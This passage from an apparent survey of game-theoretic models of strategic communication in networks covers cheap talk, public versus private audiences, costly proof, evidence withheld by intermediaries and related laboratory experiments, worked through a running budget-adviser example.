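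For example, suppose the cost of links limits groups to two agents. The quality of information is measured by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. Everyone starts with a precision of 1. Two agents have signals that add 3, and two have signals that add 1. If agents with equally good signals pair up, the better pair reaches a precision of 7 and the worse pair a precision of 3, so the four residual variances sum to 0.95. Two mixed pairs would each reach a precision of 5, and the sum would be 0.80. As in the five-agent example, the same information does more good when it is spread out, but here the well-informed agents do not want to spread it.

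### How far congestion depends on the assumptions

Congestion arises because every signal is evidence about the same thing, so each adds less than the one before. Hagenbach and Koessler (2010) instead let the state be a sum of independent pieces, one held by each agent. An honest report then moves the listener by the same amount no matter how many others he has heard, so there is no congestion. They still find that large groups inform small ones better than the reverse, but this is because their agents want to coordinate, and an agent who is already honest with many others finds it easier to be honest with one more. The pattern between groups therefore seems to hold under more than one mechanism. Galeotti and colleagues also note that the value of an extra signal need not fall when signals differ in kind and complement one another.

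A more serious challenge is that the effect of a crowded conversation on honesty depends partly on whether people disagree about aims or about facts. Loginova (2012), in *Four Essays on Strategic Communication*, compares agents who want different things with agents who would want the same thing if they knew the facts but start with different beliefs about them. She finds congestion in the first case. In the second, it is easier to be honest with a well informed listener, because the sender expects his other evidence to bring him round to her view and so sees less need to lie. The state in Loginova's model is the sum of the agents' signals, which keeps the effect of one more report from shrinking too fast.

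The truth-telling condition also assumes that the bias gap is common knowledge. Suppose the colleague cannot tell whether an adviser shares his aims or wants 200,000 more than he does. A biased adviser would always report a high signal, so the colleague has to discount a high report even when it comes from an honest, unbiased adviser. He can still fully trust a low one.

With two agents, leaving out random messages doesn't change the best outcome, because whenever there is an equilibrium in which one agent randomises, there is also an honest equilibrium that both prefer. With three agents, Galeotti and colleagues find a range of biases for which agents 1 and 3 cannot both be honest with agent 2, but agent 1 can be honest if agent 3 randomises. Agent 3's noisy report leaves agent 2 less well informed, so a lie from agent 1 would still move agent 2's action further than agent 1 wants. The limits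 in the table above can therefore understate how much a listener learns.

Finally, agents speak only once, at the same time. Galeotti and colleagues defend this assumption for urgent decisions that leave no time for long meetings. With more rounds, agents would also have to consider what their listeners would pass on to others.

### Paying to prove a claim

People can often back up a claim if they make the effort. Loginova gives the example of managers in different countries who can either email each other briefly or travel to a meeting and review the evidence. She adds this choice to the model of Galeotti and colleagues. A *soft* link carries cheap talk and costs almost nothing. A *hard* link costs C and reveals the sender's signal with certainty. Agents set up their links before they see their signals, so the decision to meet reveals nothing about those signals.

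A soft link, such as an email, works only if the gap between the two agents' biases is small enough, so agents whose aims differ more need a hard link, such as a meeting, which works whatever the gap. Two agents set up a hard link if neither has to contribute more than the resulting fall in the listener's residual variance. That fall is the same for both agents and shrinks as the listener's in-degree grows.

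When proof becomes affordable, there is always an equilibrium in which every agent hears at least as many truthful reports as before. But proof can also drive out honest cheap talk. A hard link makes the listener better informed, so a lie told to him through a soft link moves him less, and he may have to stop believing people he used to trust. They can then convince him only by paying to prove their claims.

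Loginova's simplest case has three agents with biases 0, b and 2b, where b lies between 0.1 and 0.125. Without proof, each agent can hear only one truthful report. Suppose a hard link costs 0.015, split equally between the two agents it connects. Agent 1 hears from agent 2 through a soft link, and agent 3 then sets up a hard link to agent 1. The resulting fall in agent 1's residual variance is worth 0.025 to the three agents together, which is more than the link costs. But with two sources, agent 1 can no longer trust agent 2's unproven report, so agent 2 has to replace the soft link with a hard one. The two hard links together cost 0.03, which exceeds the gain of 0.025. The same thing happens with the other listeners, so all three agents end up better informed but worse off.

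If one side had to pay the full cost of 0.015, nobody would set up these links, because the payer's own gain is only 0.0083. Loginova proves that, when only one side pays and all hard links cost the same, being able to prove claims never lowers total welfare in the best stable equilibrium. When the two sides share the cost, each ignores the half that the other pays, so they may set up too many links. Letting them bargain over the shares does not help, because they will agree on a split whenever their joint gain exceeds the cost.

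Such losses occur only under rather special conditions. With evenly spaced biases, there must be exactly three agents. With two groups, one must be less than a third the size of the other. Kakhbod and Loginova (2023), in *When does introducing verifiable communication choices improve welfare?*, find that the contrast between bearing the burden alone and sharing it also holds for more general kinds of signal.

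The protection from making one side pay can fail when proof costs less for some pairs of agents than for others. In the three-agent case, suppose only the two agents at the ends can meet cheaply. They set up hard links in both directions, and then neither can believe the agent in the middle. Each agent still hears exactly one truthful report, but two of those reports now cost money.

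## Speaking to several neighbours at once

In private, the adviser who wants 200,000 more than her colleague cannot credibly report a single weak signal, because a lie would bring his choice closer to what she wants. Suppose a second colleague sets the budget for a twin programme with the same need. He wants that budget to exceed the need by 400,000, while she again wants it to exceed the need by 200,000. She cannot credibly report to him in private either, because she would be tempted to call a high signal low.

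If both colleagues must hear the same message, she can be honest. Each has one signal of his own and no other adviser, so a false report moves each decision by 250,000. If she overstates a low signal, the first colleague's choice moves, on average, from 200,000 below her ideal to 50,000 above it, which lowers her loss by 0.0375. But the second colleague's choice moves from 200,000 above her ideal to 450,000 above it, which raises her loss by 0.1625, so she is worse off overall. Understating a high signal has the same effect with the colleagues' roles swapped.

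An *audience* is a set of agents who must all receive the same message from a sender. Here the sender is truthful to each member because the other receives the same message.

### How one listener affects what another can believe

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) was the first paper to analyse this effect. In its model, the sender knows which of two states is true. Each of two listeners chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the state. Let v₁ be the sender's gain in state 1 when the first listener believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let v₂ be the same gain in state 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the sender's corresponding gains from the second listener's beliefs. The sender can be honest with the first listener in private if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and with both listeners in public if neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative. These conditions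 give five possible cases.

| Case | Honesty in private | Honesty in public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both listeners | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | With one listener | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | With neither listener | Yes |
| Subversion | With one listener | No |
| No communication | With neither listener | No |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate mutual discipline with a firm whose managers talk to bond raters and a union. The managers always want a high rating and low wage demands, so neither listener would believe them in private. Suppose a high rating is worth 5 to a profitable firm, which wants to borrow and expand, but only 2 to a struggling one. High wage demands cost the profitable firm 3 and the struggling firm 4. If the managers can make only one announcement to both listeners, they do better to tell the truth, whether the firm is profitable or struggling.

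This works only because the stakes vary with the state. If a high rating were always worth 5 and high wage demands always cost 3, the managers would announce high profits in every state, and nobody would believe them.

Subversion occurs when the temptation to mislead one listener is strong enough to prevent honest communication with another when both hear the same message. The writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it, and diplomats may say nothing of substance if the public can hear them. But a sender who would be honest with each listener separately is also honest with both together, because if lying would not benefit the sender with either listener, it would not benefit the sender overall.

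A sender who could be honest in public may still prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each thinks the chances are about even, both stay with the firm. An honest announcement would make the loser leave, so a boss who wants to keep both does better by revealing nothing. Both employees would prefer the announcement.

### Weighing the audience

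Galeotti and colleagues extend the analysis to audiences of any size, in the model where each agent holds one 0-or-1 signal. As before, one false report shifts listener j's decision by δ_j = 1/(k_j + 3), where k_j is j's in-degree. If agent i overstates a low signal, her expected loss from j's decision changes by

δ_j² − 2δ_j(b_i − b_j).

The lie does not pay if these changes add up to zero or more over the whole audience. Understating a high signal gives the same expression with the sign of b_i − b_j reversed. Putting the two together, Galeotti and colleagues find that agent i can be honest with audience J if

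|b_i − Σγ_j b_j| ≤ ½ Σγ_j δ_j, where γ_j = δ_j / Σδ_j

and all the sums run over the members of J. The sender's bias must be close to a weighted average of the listeners' biases. Better-informed listeners count for less in this average, because a lie moves them less. With a single listener, the condition reduces to the one for private messages.

A better-informed listener makes it harder for a speaker to be honest in private, but can make it easier when the speaker addresses several listeners at once. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with four agents whose biases are −1, 0, β and slightly more than β, where β is greater than 1. Agent 2, whose bias is 0, must send the same message to agents 1 and 3, and all other messages are private. She could not be honest with either of them alone, because their biases differ from hers by at least the whole range of the state.

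Suppose first that agents 1 and 3 have no other truthful source. A lie moves each of them by 1/4, so they count equally, and the average of their biases is (β − 1)/2. The condition becomes β − 1 ≤ 1/4, so agent 2 can be honest if β is at most 5/4. If β is larger, she would understate a high signal, because pulling agent 3 down would help her more than pulling agent 1 down would hurt her.

Now let agent 4, who has almost the same bias as agent 3, report truthfully to agent 3. A lie from agent 2 then moves agent 3 by only 1/5, and the weights become 5/9 for agent 1 and 4/9 for agent 3. The condition is

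2(4β − 5)/9 ≤ 41/180,

which allows β to be as high as 241/160, or about 1.51. When β is between 5/4 and 241/160, agent 2 can be honest only if agent 4 also informs agent 3.

However, giving agent 3 more advisers does not always help, because it raises the lower limit on β as well as the upper one. With two like-minded advisers besides agent 2, β must be between about 1.23 and 1.77. If β is 1.2, agent 3 now responds too little to keep agent 2 honest, so agent 2 would overstate a low signal to pull agent 1 up.

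### Private, public or in between

Galeotti and colleagues also compare forums for two groups of equal size, each with its own shared bias. In a *mixed* arrangement, each agent addresses her own group and some members of the other group together, and speaks to everyone else privately. For two groups of four, their condition gives the following numbers of truthful reports per agent in the best equilibrium.

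| Bias gap between the groups | Private messages | Public messages | Best mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 or 0 | 4 |

At a gap of 0.04, everyone is honest with everyone, and the forum makes no difference.

When the two groups' biases differ by 0.08, agents cannot be honest in private with members of the other group. Each agent already hears from three members of her own group, and a fourth source would be honest with her only if their biases differed by at most 0.071. In public, everyone can still be honest, because a lie meant for the four outsiders would also mislead three allies. The average bias of the audience differs from the speaker's by 0.046, which is below the limit of 0.05.

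At a gap of 0.20, at most one agent can speak honestly in public, and she hears nothing from the others. Private messages let members of each group inform one another. The mixed arrangement is better still, because each agent addresses her three allies and one outsider together. The average bias of this audience differs from her own by 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.071.

For groups of this size, private messages overtake public ones at a gap of about 0.144, and a mixed arrangement beats both from there up to about 0.286. Galeotti and colleagues prove that, for equal groups in general, some mixed arrangement is at least as good as the other two forums. Their model does not let an agent send the same listener both a public and a private message, so she cannot privately tell the outsider something different afterwards. In practice, an organiser who relies on a mixed meeting would have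 to prevent such private follow-ups.

### When agents also want to match each other

So far, the agents have not cared whether their decisions agree. Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), in *Strategic Communication Networks*, study agents who do, such as the divisions of a firm or the members of a political party. Agent i chooses an action a_i and loses

(1 − α)(a_i − θ − b_i)² + [α/(n − 1)] Σ(a_i − a_j)²,

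where n is the number of agents, the sum runs over all the others, and α is the weight on matching them. Each agent's signal can take two values, a distance D apart, and the state is the sum of all the signals. The signals are independent, so there is no congestion, but a sender's honesty depends on how many people hear from her.

Messages are private, so a sender who is supposed to inform a set of r listeners could lie to all of them or to only some. Honesty is an equilibrium if it survives every such lie. For every subset of r′ listeners, the sender's bias must differ from the subset's average bias by no more than

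D(n − 1 + α)(n − 1 − αr′) / [2(n − 1)(n − 1 − αr)].

Hagenbach and Koessler give an example with four agents, in which α is 1/2 and D is about 5.14. The limits are then as follows.

| Listeners the sender informs | Limit for lies to one | Limit for lies to two | Limit for lies to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3 | n/a |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The limit is higher for lies to fewer listeners because such lies leave the sender less coordinated with her listeners as a group. If she misleads all three, she can move her own action along with theirs, but if she misleads only one, she cannot match both him and the two who know the truth.

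Informing more listeners also raises the limit for a lie to any one of them. A listener who wants to match the others responds cautiously to news they have not heard. In the example, a lone listener moves his action by 60 per cent of the change in the signal, each of two listeners by 75 per cent, and each of three by the full amount. A lie is therefore more likely to push a listener too far if he thinks everyone has heard the same thing.

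A sender may thus be able to tell the truth to a group but not to any one member of it. Suppose the biases are −4.1, 0, 3.8 and 4.1, and agent 2 is the sender. Each listener's bias differs from hers by at least 3.8. The limit is 3 if she informs one listener and 3.75 for each if she informs two, so she cannot be honest with only one or two of them. If she informs all three, the limit is 5 for each listener and 4 for the average of a pair. Agents 3 and 4 have an average bias of 3.95, and the average for the whole group is 1.27, so she can be honest with all three.

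The discipline that Farrell and Gibbons described depended on the sender giving all listeners the same message. Here the sender could tell each listener something different, but the wish to coordinate stops her from doing so.

A common message still makes honesty easier. An earlier draft, *Strategic communication networks* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2008), also covers messages that a whole group must hear. The sender must lie to everyone or to no one, so only the group's average bias matters. If four agents have biases of −6, 0, 6 and 6, agent 2 cannot inform anyone in private, because each listener's bias differs from hers by more than 5, but she can inform all three in public, because their average bias is 2.

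A sender sometimes has to choose whom to inform. With biases of 0, 2.2, 3.2 and 3.7, agent 1 can be honest in private with agents 2 and 3, or with agents 2 and 4, but not with all three, whose average bias is just over 3. So agents 3 and 4 want different equilibria. An agent who is left out is worse off than if agent 1 had told nobody, because the others now act on information he lacks and he finds it harder to match their actions. In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, by contrast, an extra truthful report benefits everyone.

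Total welfare still rises whenever senders inform more listeners. According to the earlier draft, if agents can prove their signals, there is an equilibrium in which everyone learns everything, whatever the biases and whether messages are private or public. It relies on listeners suspecting the sender of hiding what she has a motive to hide. When messages are private, a listener who wants a higher action than the sender assumes that she is hiding a high signal, and one who wants a lower action assumes a low signal. When messages are public, all listeners must draw the same conclusion, which depends on whether the sender's bias is above or below the group's average.

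Whether the sender speaks in public or in private matters again if the proof is partial. Suppose a sender with a below-average bias can prove only that the state is no higher than some limit. In public she proves the lowest limit she can, because she wants to bring the group's actions down. In private, if a listener wants a much lower action than she does, she would rather show him weaker proof, so that he thinks the state is higher than it is.

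### When agents match only their neighbours

In Hagenbach and Koessler's model, everyone wants to match everyone else. In Bhowmik and colleagues' model, agents want to match only their neighbours in the network, so reports in their three-agent star can stay coarse even when all the agents have the same bias. Each agent's signal is a number between 0 and 1. The centre responds only partly to an outer agent's report, because he also wants to match the other outer agent, who has not heard it. She tries to make up for this by exaggerating. If her signal is s, she would like the centre to believe that it is (5s − 1)/3, so she wants 0.8 to pass for 1 and 0.2 to pass for 0.

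Her reports can therefore reveal only which interval her signal falls in. However many intervals she uses, the lowest covers all signals below about 0.39, and the highest covers all those above about 0.61.

A complete network with public messages avoids this problem, but reports become less precise when one listener is an outlier. If three agents have biases of 0, 0 and 0.3, the first agent's public report can distinguish only two intervals, even though she and the second agent want the same thing. With biases of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the middle agent can report as finely as she wishes, because her differences with the other two cancel out.

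Differences in how much agents care about coordination can also make someone keep information from everybody. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, considers agents with no bias who want to match both the state and particular other agents. Ann puts weight α on matching Bob. Bob and Carol put weight β on matching each other, and neither tries to match Ann. All three put their remaining weight on matching the state, and each has a private signal about it. Ann will receive an extra signal, and she must decide before seeing it whether to publish it or keep it to herself.

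Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.9, and let each private signal be nine times as precise as the extra one. An agent who cared only about the state would give the extra signal a weight of 0.1. If Ann publishes it, Bob gives it a weight of 0.53, because he knows that Carol has seen it too and that it helps them to match. His mean squared error about the state then rises from 1 to 2.7 times the variance of a private signal. This makes it harder for Ann to be close to both the state and Bob, as she wants.

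| | Ann keeps the signal | Ann publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's expected loss | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Total expected loss of all three | 5.00 | 2.58 |

Ann keeps the signal private to avoid a loss of 0.03, although publishing it would almost halve the total loss.

Murayama relates this to *Katz–Bonacich centrality*, which in this model measures how strongly an agent wants to match others. It also takes into account whom those others want to match, and so on. The weight an agent gives to a public signal is proportional to her centrality, which is 2.4 for Ann and 5.3 each for Bob and Carol. An agent is likely to withhold when her own centrality is low compared with that of the people she follows. If every agent put the same total weight on matching others, Ann would always publish.

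Unlike the budget adviser, Ann prefers secrecy even before she knows the signal, and she does not want to make Bob's estimate of the state too high or too low.

### Laboratory tests

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the five cases of Farrell and Gibbons with 48 Princeton students, in four sessions of twelve. The students first played six two-person games three times each, with roles and partners drawn at random every time. The sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent one of two messages, and the receiver then chose one of two actions. The students also played games in which one sender sent the same message to two receivers. Each of these was the sum of two games with one receiver each, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

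Each of the five cases had two component games, which gave ten comparisons. Senders behaved as the theory predicts in all ten. They became more truthful under one-sided and mutual discipline, became less truthful under subversion, and did not change in the other two cases. Receivers adjusted their trust as predicted in eight comparisons. In one of the remaining two, their trust moved in the predicted direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

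The receivers seemed to focus mostly on the sender's incentives towards themselves and to partly ignore the other receiver. A receiver who does this trusts the sender too little under mutual discipline and too much under subversion. The errors tended to disappear as the students gained experience, and learning was fastest in the games where behaviour had been furthest from the theory. Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the two-person games, where, as in earlier experiments, senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers trusted them too much.

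The receivers in these games did not affect each other's payoffs, but they did in the experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016). The sender played an established firm with a reason to understate the size of its market to two potential entrants. Senders' messages were again more truthful than the standard theory predicts, and the entrants noticed this. But they did not use it to make good entry decisions, and neither entry nor payoffs were more efficient than they could have been without communication.

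## Evidence that must pass through intermediaries

If the adviser has an audit and her colleague knows she has it, she has to show it to him, because he would be suspicious if she didn't. This is true only if she can give it to him directly. In many organisations she would have to send it through other people, any of whom could withhold it.

Squintani models evidence passing along a chain of agents. An expert learns the state and can either prove it to the next agent or say nothing. Each intermediary who receives the proof faces the same choice, and the last agent makes the decision. If one agent withholds the evidence, nobody further along sees it, and the decision maker cannot tell who withheld it. All the agents care about the decision and know one another's biases.

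A path has a *bias reversal* if one agent on it has a higher bias than the decision maker and another has a lower one. Squintani's main result is that the decision maker learns every state if and only if the path has no bias reversal.

### Why suspicion fails

Suppose first that everyone else on the path wants a higher decision than the decision maker does. He can treat silence as proof of the lowest possible state, so nobody gains by withholding evidence.

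No other outcome is an equilibrium, because evidence unravels along the chain as it does between two people. The last agent before him would pass on evidence of any state above the estimate he forms when he hears nothing. Knowing this, the agent before her would pass it on too, and so on back to the expert. The number and order of the intermediaries make no difference.

Now suppose a programme's director receives the audit and must go through a finance officer to reach the colleague who sets the budget. The director wants the budget to be 300,000 above the programme's need, and the officer wants it to be 100,000 below. The colleague has a bias of zero and wants the budget to equal the need.

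If the person setting the budget treats silence as proof that the programme needs nothing, the director sends every audit, but the officer withholds any that shows a need below 200,000, because the officer would then prefer a budget of zero. If silence is treated as proof of a need of 1 million, the officer passes on every audit received, but the director withholds any that shows a need above 400,000. Any belief about silence that deters one of them from withholding audits gives the other a reason to withhold some.

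Suppose he instead responds to silence with 500,000. The director then hides audits that show needs below 500,000, and the officer withholds those that show needs between 500,000 and 700,000. The hidden needs average 350,000, so his response is too high. If he lowers it to 350,000, the hidden needs run from zero to 550,000 and average 275,000. Each such step halves the distance between his response and the equilibrium of 200,000.

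At that point the director hides needs below 200,000, and the officer hides those between 200,000 and 400,000. If the need is 100,000, the director wants 400,000 and withholds the audit to get the 200,000 that silence brings. The officer would pass on this audit but never receives it. If the need is 300,000, the director passes on the audit, but the officer withholds it because silence brings exactly the 200,000 the officer wants.

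The need is in the hidden range 40 per cent of the time, and its variance within that range is 0.4²/12. The residual variance is therefore 0.4³/12, or 0.0053, which is 6.4 per cent of the colleague's initial variance. All three have an expected loss 0.0053 higher than under full disclosure, so before anyone sees an audit, they would all prefer the director to deal with the colleague directly.

When the state is uniformly distributed, how much stays hidden depends only on the smaller of the two opposing biases, measured relative to the decision maker's own bias. If that smaller bias has size m, the hidden range is 4m wide and a fraction (4m)³ of the prior variance remains.

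| Smaller opposing bias | States hidden | Prior variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 21.6% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 51.2% |
| 0.25 or more | 100% | 100% |

A director who wanted 900,000 more than the need would do no more damage than one who wants 300,000 more, because the hidden range already reaches down to zero. If the officer had the stronger bias, the hidden range would be at the top instead. On a longer path, only the agent with the most extreme bias in each direction matters.

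When both biases exceed 1/4, no evidence reaches the colleague. The colleague always chooses 500,000, the director hides every need below that figure, and the officer withholds every audit that shows a need above it.

### Why the best network is a line

Squintani next supposes that a group forms its links before anyone knows who will hold evidence or who will decide. The expert and the decision maker are then drawn at random, and any pair is possible. All links cost the same. If that cost is positive but low enough that the group does best to keep everyone connected, the unique best network is a line ordered by bias, in which each agent has links only to the agents with the next lower and next higher biases.

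A *tree* connects n agents with the fewest possible links, n − 1, and has exactly one path between any two agents. On the ordered line, every agent between the expert and the decision maker is on the expert's side of the decision maker, so no path has a reversal.

Every tree except the line ordered by bias has a reversal. If an agent in a tree has two neighbours whose biases are both higher than hers, evidence from the one with the higher bias (the expert) can reach the other (the decision maker) only through her. The decision maker's bias then lies between the expert's and hers, which is a reversal. The same happens if both neighbours have lower biases than hers. In a tree without reversals, each agent can therefore have at most one neighbour with a higher bias and one with a lower bias, and only the ordered line satisfies this. Networks with loops may also let all the evidence through,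 but they need more links.

A path may carry all of an agent's evidence in one direction but not in the other. Consider three agents numbered from lowest to highest bias, where the only links connect agent 1 to agents 2 and 3. Agent 2's evidence always reaches agent 3, because agents 1 and 2 both want a lower decision than agent 3 does. Some of agent 3's evidence does not reach agent 2, because agent 3 wants a higher decision than agent 2 does and agent 1 wants a lower one.

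If information is only lost in transit, never withheld on purpose, the best network is a star, in which one hub is linked to everyone else, because no message has to travel more than two links. But in a star of four or more agents, the hub has at least three neighbours, so two of them must be on the same side of it. Squintani points out that the star is the most centralised tree and the line the least.

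A reversal in a star can lose little information, however. Suppose the state is uniform, four agents have biases of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the second agent is the hub. Only one of the twelve possible pairs of expert and decision maker has a reversal, the one in which the fourth agent is the expert and the third is the decision maker. Even then, only 6.4 per cent of the variance remains. If all pairs are equally likely, the average remaining variance is about half a per cent. The line is still better, since it has the same number of links and leaves no variance.

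### Whether agents would build the line

In Squintani's game of network formation, each agent lists the others she is willing to link to. If two agents list each other, a link forms and each pays c. Nobody listing anyone is an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by listing someone who does not list her. Squintani therefore asks which networks would survive if any coalition could change its members' links and compensate those who lose. When c is low enough, only the ordered line survives, because the whole group would gain by switching to it from any other network.

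When links cost more, the line network may fail to form even when it is best for the group, because each agent counts only her own gain. In Squintani's example, an agent who cares little about a neighbour's decisions will not pay much for the link between them.

It can also fail when everyone cares equally about all decisions. With three agents, a uniform state and all pairs equally likely, each agent's expected loss without links includes a residual variance of 0.083. The line removes this variance for all three, for a total gain of 0.25. Its total cost is 4c, since each of its two links costs c to the agent at each end. The line is therefore best for the group if c is below 0.0625. But the middle agent pays 2c for a gain of 0.083, so she drops both links if c is above about 0.042. When c is between these two values, no network is stable, because the middle agent would leave the line and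 the group would leave any other network for it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

So far, agents could prove only the exact state or nothing. Squintani also lets them prove something vaguer, such as that the need is below 400,000. Paths without a reversal still allow full disclosure. Paths with a reversal may let some information through, but never all of it, because the decision maker can learn only what every agent on the path knew and chose to pass on.

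The condition also still applies if the expert has only a noisy signal, and if losses are not quadratic, as long as higher signals make everyone want a higher decision and the agents keep the same order. With these more general payoffs, the agents may no longer agree in advance on how much disclosure they want. Squintani therefore has to define the best network as the cheapest one that transmits all the information, which leaves open whether everyone would want it.

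The line also works with several experts and several decision makers, provided each expert's signal adds information to the others. The decision maker interprets each missing signal sceptically, according to the direction of its sender's bias. In Squintani's political application, a politician who hears nothing can therefore tell which side withheld information.

Accidental losses are more of a problem. If each link sometimes loses a message, the decision maker can't be sure that silence is deliberate, so agents can withhold unfavourable evidence, as they do in Dye's model of a sender who may have no evidence. Suppose evidence must cross four links, each of which loses 1 per cent of messages, and everyone on the path wants a decision at least 0.1 higher than the decision maker does. Accidents stop only 4 per cent of messages, but the decision maker hears nothing 20 per cent of the time, because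 the agents withhold evidence of every state below about 0.17. About 11 per cent of the prior variance remains, compared with 4 per cent if nobody withheld evidence. The finance officer's opposing bias in the budget example leaves a smaller share than this 11 per cent.

Squintani proves that the line remains best if losses are rare enough and the cost of a link is neither very low nor very high. Backup routes are worth having when the cost is very low, and it may be better to leave an agent out when it is very high. Losses may have to be very rare for the line to remain best. In the example with four agents and biases 0.1 apart, the star does better once each link loses more than about 0.6 per cent of messages, because messages travel further on the line and each extra link makes it easier for agents to pass off withheld evidence as lost.

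The group also has to know everyone's bias when it forms its links. If the agents will learn one another's biases only later, Squintani finds that the best network links every pair, unless links are too expensive. If two agents were left unlinked, they might turn out to have the lowest and second-lowest biases, and evidence going from the lowest to the second-lowest would have to pass through someone with a higher bias than either. Linking every pair of ten agents takes 45 links instead of nine.

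Squintani leaves open what happens if the agents never learn one another's biases. Even a direct link can then fail, for example when the colleague cannot tell whether his adviser wants a larger or smaller budget.

### How an intermediary can improve cheap talk

In Squintani's model, direct contact already reveals everything, so an intermediary can never improve on it. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, instead study a chain in which each agent can tell the next one anything. In this chain, intermediaries can make communication more informative and their order can matter, but only if agents randomise.

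Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, derive the equilibria that lead to two possible decisions, and their formulas apply to the director and the finance officer. Suppose the director knows the programme's need but has no audit to prove it. She could not credibly tell the colleague anything directly, because her bias is 0.3 and, with a uniformly distributed state, cheap talk breaks down once the bias reaches 1/4.

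With the officer in between, there is an equilibrium in which the director truthfully reports whether the need is above or below 200,000. The officer always passes on a low report, but changes a high report to a low one 37.5 per cent of the time. The colleague sets the budget at 400,000 when he hears "low" and at 600,000 when he hears "high".

After a high report, the officer expects a need of 600,000 and so wants a budget of 500,000. This is midway between the budgets that the two messages produce, so the officer is indifferent between them. The officer's distortion also makes the director honest. Because the officer sometimes sends "low" when the need is high, the colleague responds to "low" with 400,000 instead of 100,000. A director with a need of 100,000 wants exactly 400,000 and so has no reason to exaggerate.

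The residual variance falls from 0.083 to 0.073. An officer with a bias of −0.133 would lower it to 0.070. No neutral mediator could do better, according to a formula that *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) takes from Goltsman and colleagues (2009). Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that for any sender bias, some mediator with an interest in the decision does as well as the best neutral one.

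The officer therefore helps when the director can offer only her word, but does harm when she has an audit. The colleague is still much better informed with the audit, because the residual variance is only 0.0053 even with the officer's interference.

Ambrus and colleagues argue that the officer does not have to randomise in exactly the right proportion, which may seem implausible behaviour. If the others are slightly unsure of the officer's bias, an officer with any given bias can definitely prefer one of the two messages, and the choice looks random only to the others.

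An intermediary can be useful without opposing the expert's bias. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, consider four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose the expert wants a decision 0.6 above the state. In direct cheap talk, she can at most reveal whether the state is 0, which leaves a residual variance of 0.5.

If the expert instead reports through a mediator who has no bias with probability 0.9 and otherwise wants a decision 1 above the state, she can truthfully reveal whether the state is 0, 1 or one of the two higher states. The residual variance then falls to 0.20. In state 0 she would like a decision of 0.6, so she is tempted to report state 1, which usually leads to a decision of 0.9. But a biased mediator would turn that report into the highest message, which leads to a decision of 2.43, and the one in ten chance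 of this deters her.

Intermediaries can also deter each other from lying if they work in parallel. In another example from Ambrus and colleagues' appendix, a sender with a bias of 0.1 could report directly to the decision maker whether the state is above or below 0.3. A single intermediary with a bias of 0.8 would turn every low report into a high one. If the sender reports to two such intermediaries, who each report to the decision maker, the decision maker can choose 0 whenever their reports disagree, so neither intermediary gains by lying alone.

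The advice to put similar people together carries over from evidence to cheap talk in at least one setting. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) finds that a manager should divide employees who pass cheap talk up to her into groups of similar bias.

An intermediary's effect also changes when the sender can commit in advance to how she will produce information. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) shows that, in this case, a single intermediary never benefits the sender, but adding a second may.

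### Making it public who holds the evidence

The colleague's suspicion fails because he cannot tell whether the director or the officer kept the audit. If a public log showed who had it, he could treat silence as proof that the need was zero if the director still had the audit, and 1 million if the officer did. Neither would gain by keeping it, so the audit would reach him despite the bias reversal.

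Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, develops this idea in a model where holders can delay passing evidence on. The evidence is a sealed record, such as a compliance file. Everyone knows it exists, how old it is, who holds it and when each review takes place, but the public learns its contents only when it reaches the decision maker. At each review, the holder either keeps the record or passes it forward.

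When the holder keeps the record, the public can rule out any contents that would have led the holder to pass it on. In one of Buhai's examples, the gap between the holder's estimate of the state and the public's has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At the first review the holder keeps the record, which shows that the gap is between −0.6 and 0.6. At a later review the record passes to the next holder, which rules out gaps between −0.2 and 0.2. The variance of the gap is now 0.17, although the public has not seen the contents.

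Without the log, outsiders could not draw these conclusions, because they would not know whether a review had taken place or which holder had kept the record.

Buhai proves that the record eventually reaches the decision maker even if the path has bias reversals, but this takes more than a log. Reviews must keep recurring, and a holder must lose reputation each time she keeps the record at one. The state must also change over time, so that an old record matters less and less to current decisions. Eventually the influence that a holder gains by keeping it is worth less to her than her reputation, and she moves it on at the next review. (The guarantee also requires the holder's information and reputation to stay within certain bounds.)

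For example, suppose the most a holder could gain by withholding the record starts at four times the reputational loss and halves every year. In the simplest version of Buhai's model, the range of contents the holder would hide is 42 per cent narrower after one year and disappears after two.

This is weaker than full disclosure, because the ageing that leads a holder to release the record also makes it less useful to the decision maker. A larger reputational penalty makes the holder release it sooner. If the penalty is at least as large as the initial gain, she releases it at the first review.

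Buhai also considers sending certified copies of the same record along two routes. If the holder on one route withholds her copy at a review, the public learns something about the other copy too. Under some conditions, this narrows the range of contents that the second holder would withhold. A second route can therefore be worth its cost here, although it would not be between two agents on the ordered line in Squintani's basic model.

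The agents may still not build the second route, which needs one link from the expert to the new holder and another from that holder to the decision maker. Neither link is useful without the other, so if agents agree on links one pair at a time, each pair may refuse to pay for its own, even when the complete route would benefit the group.

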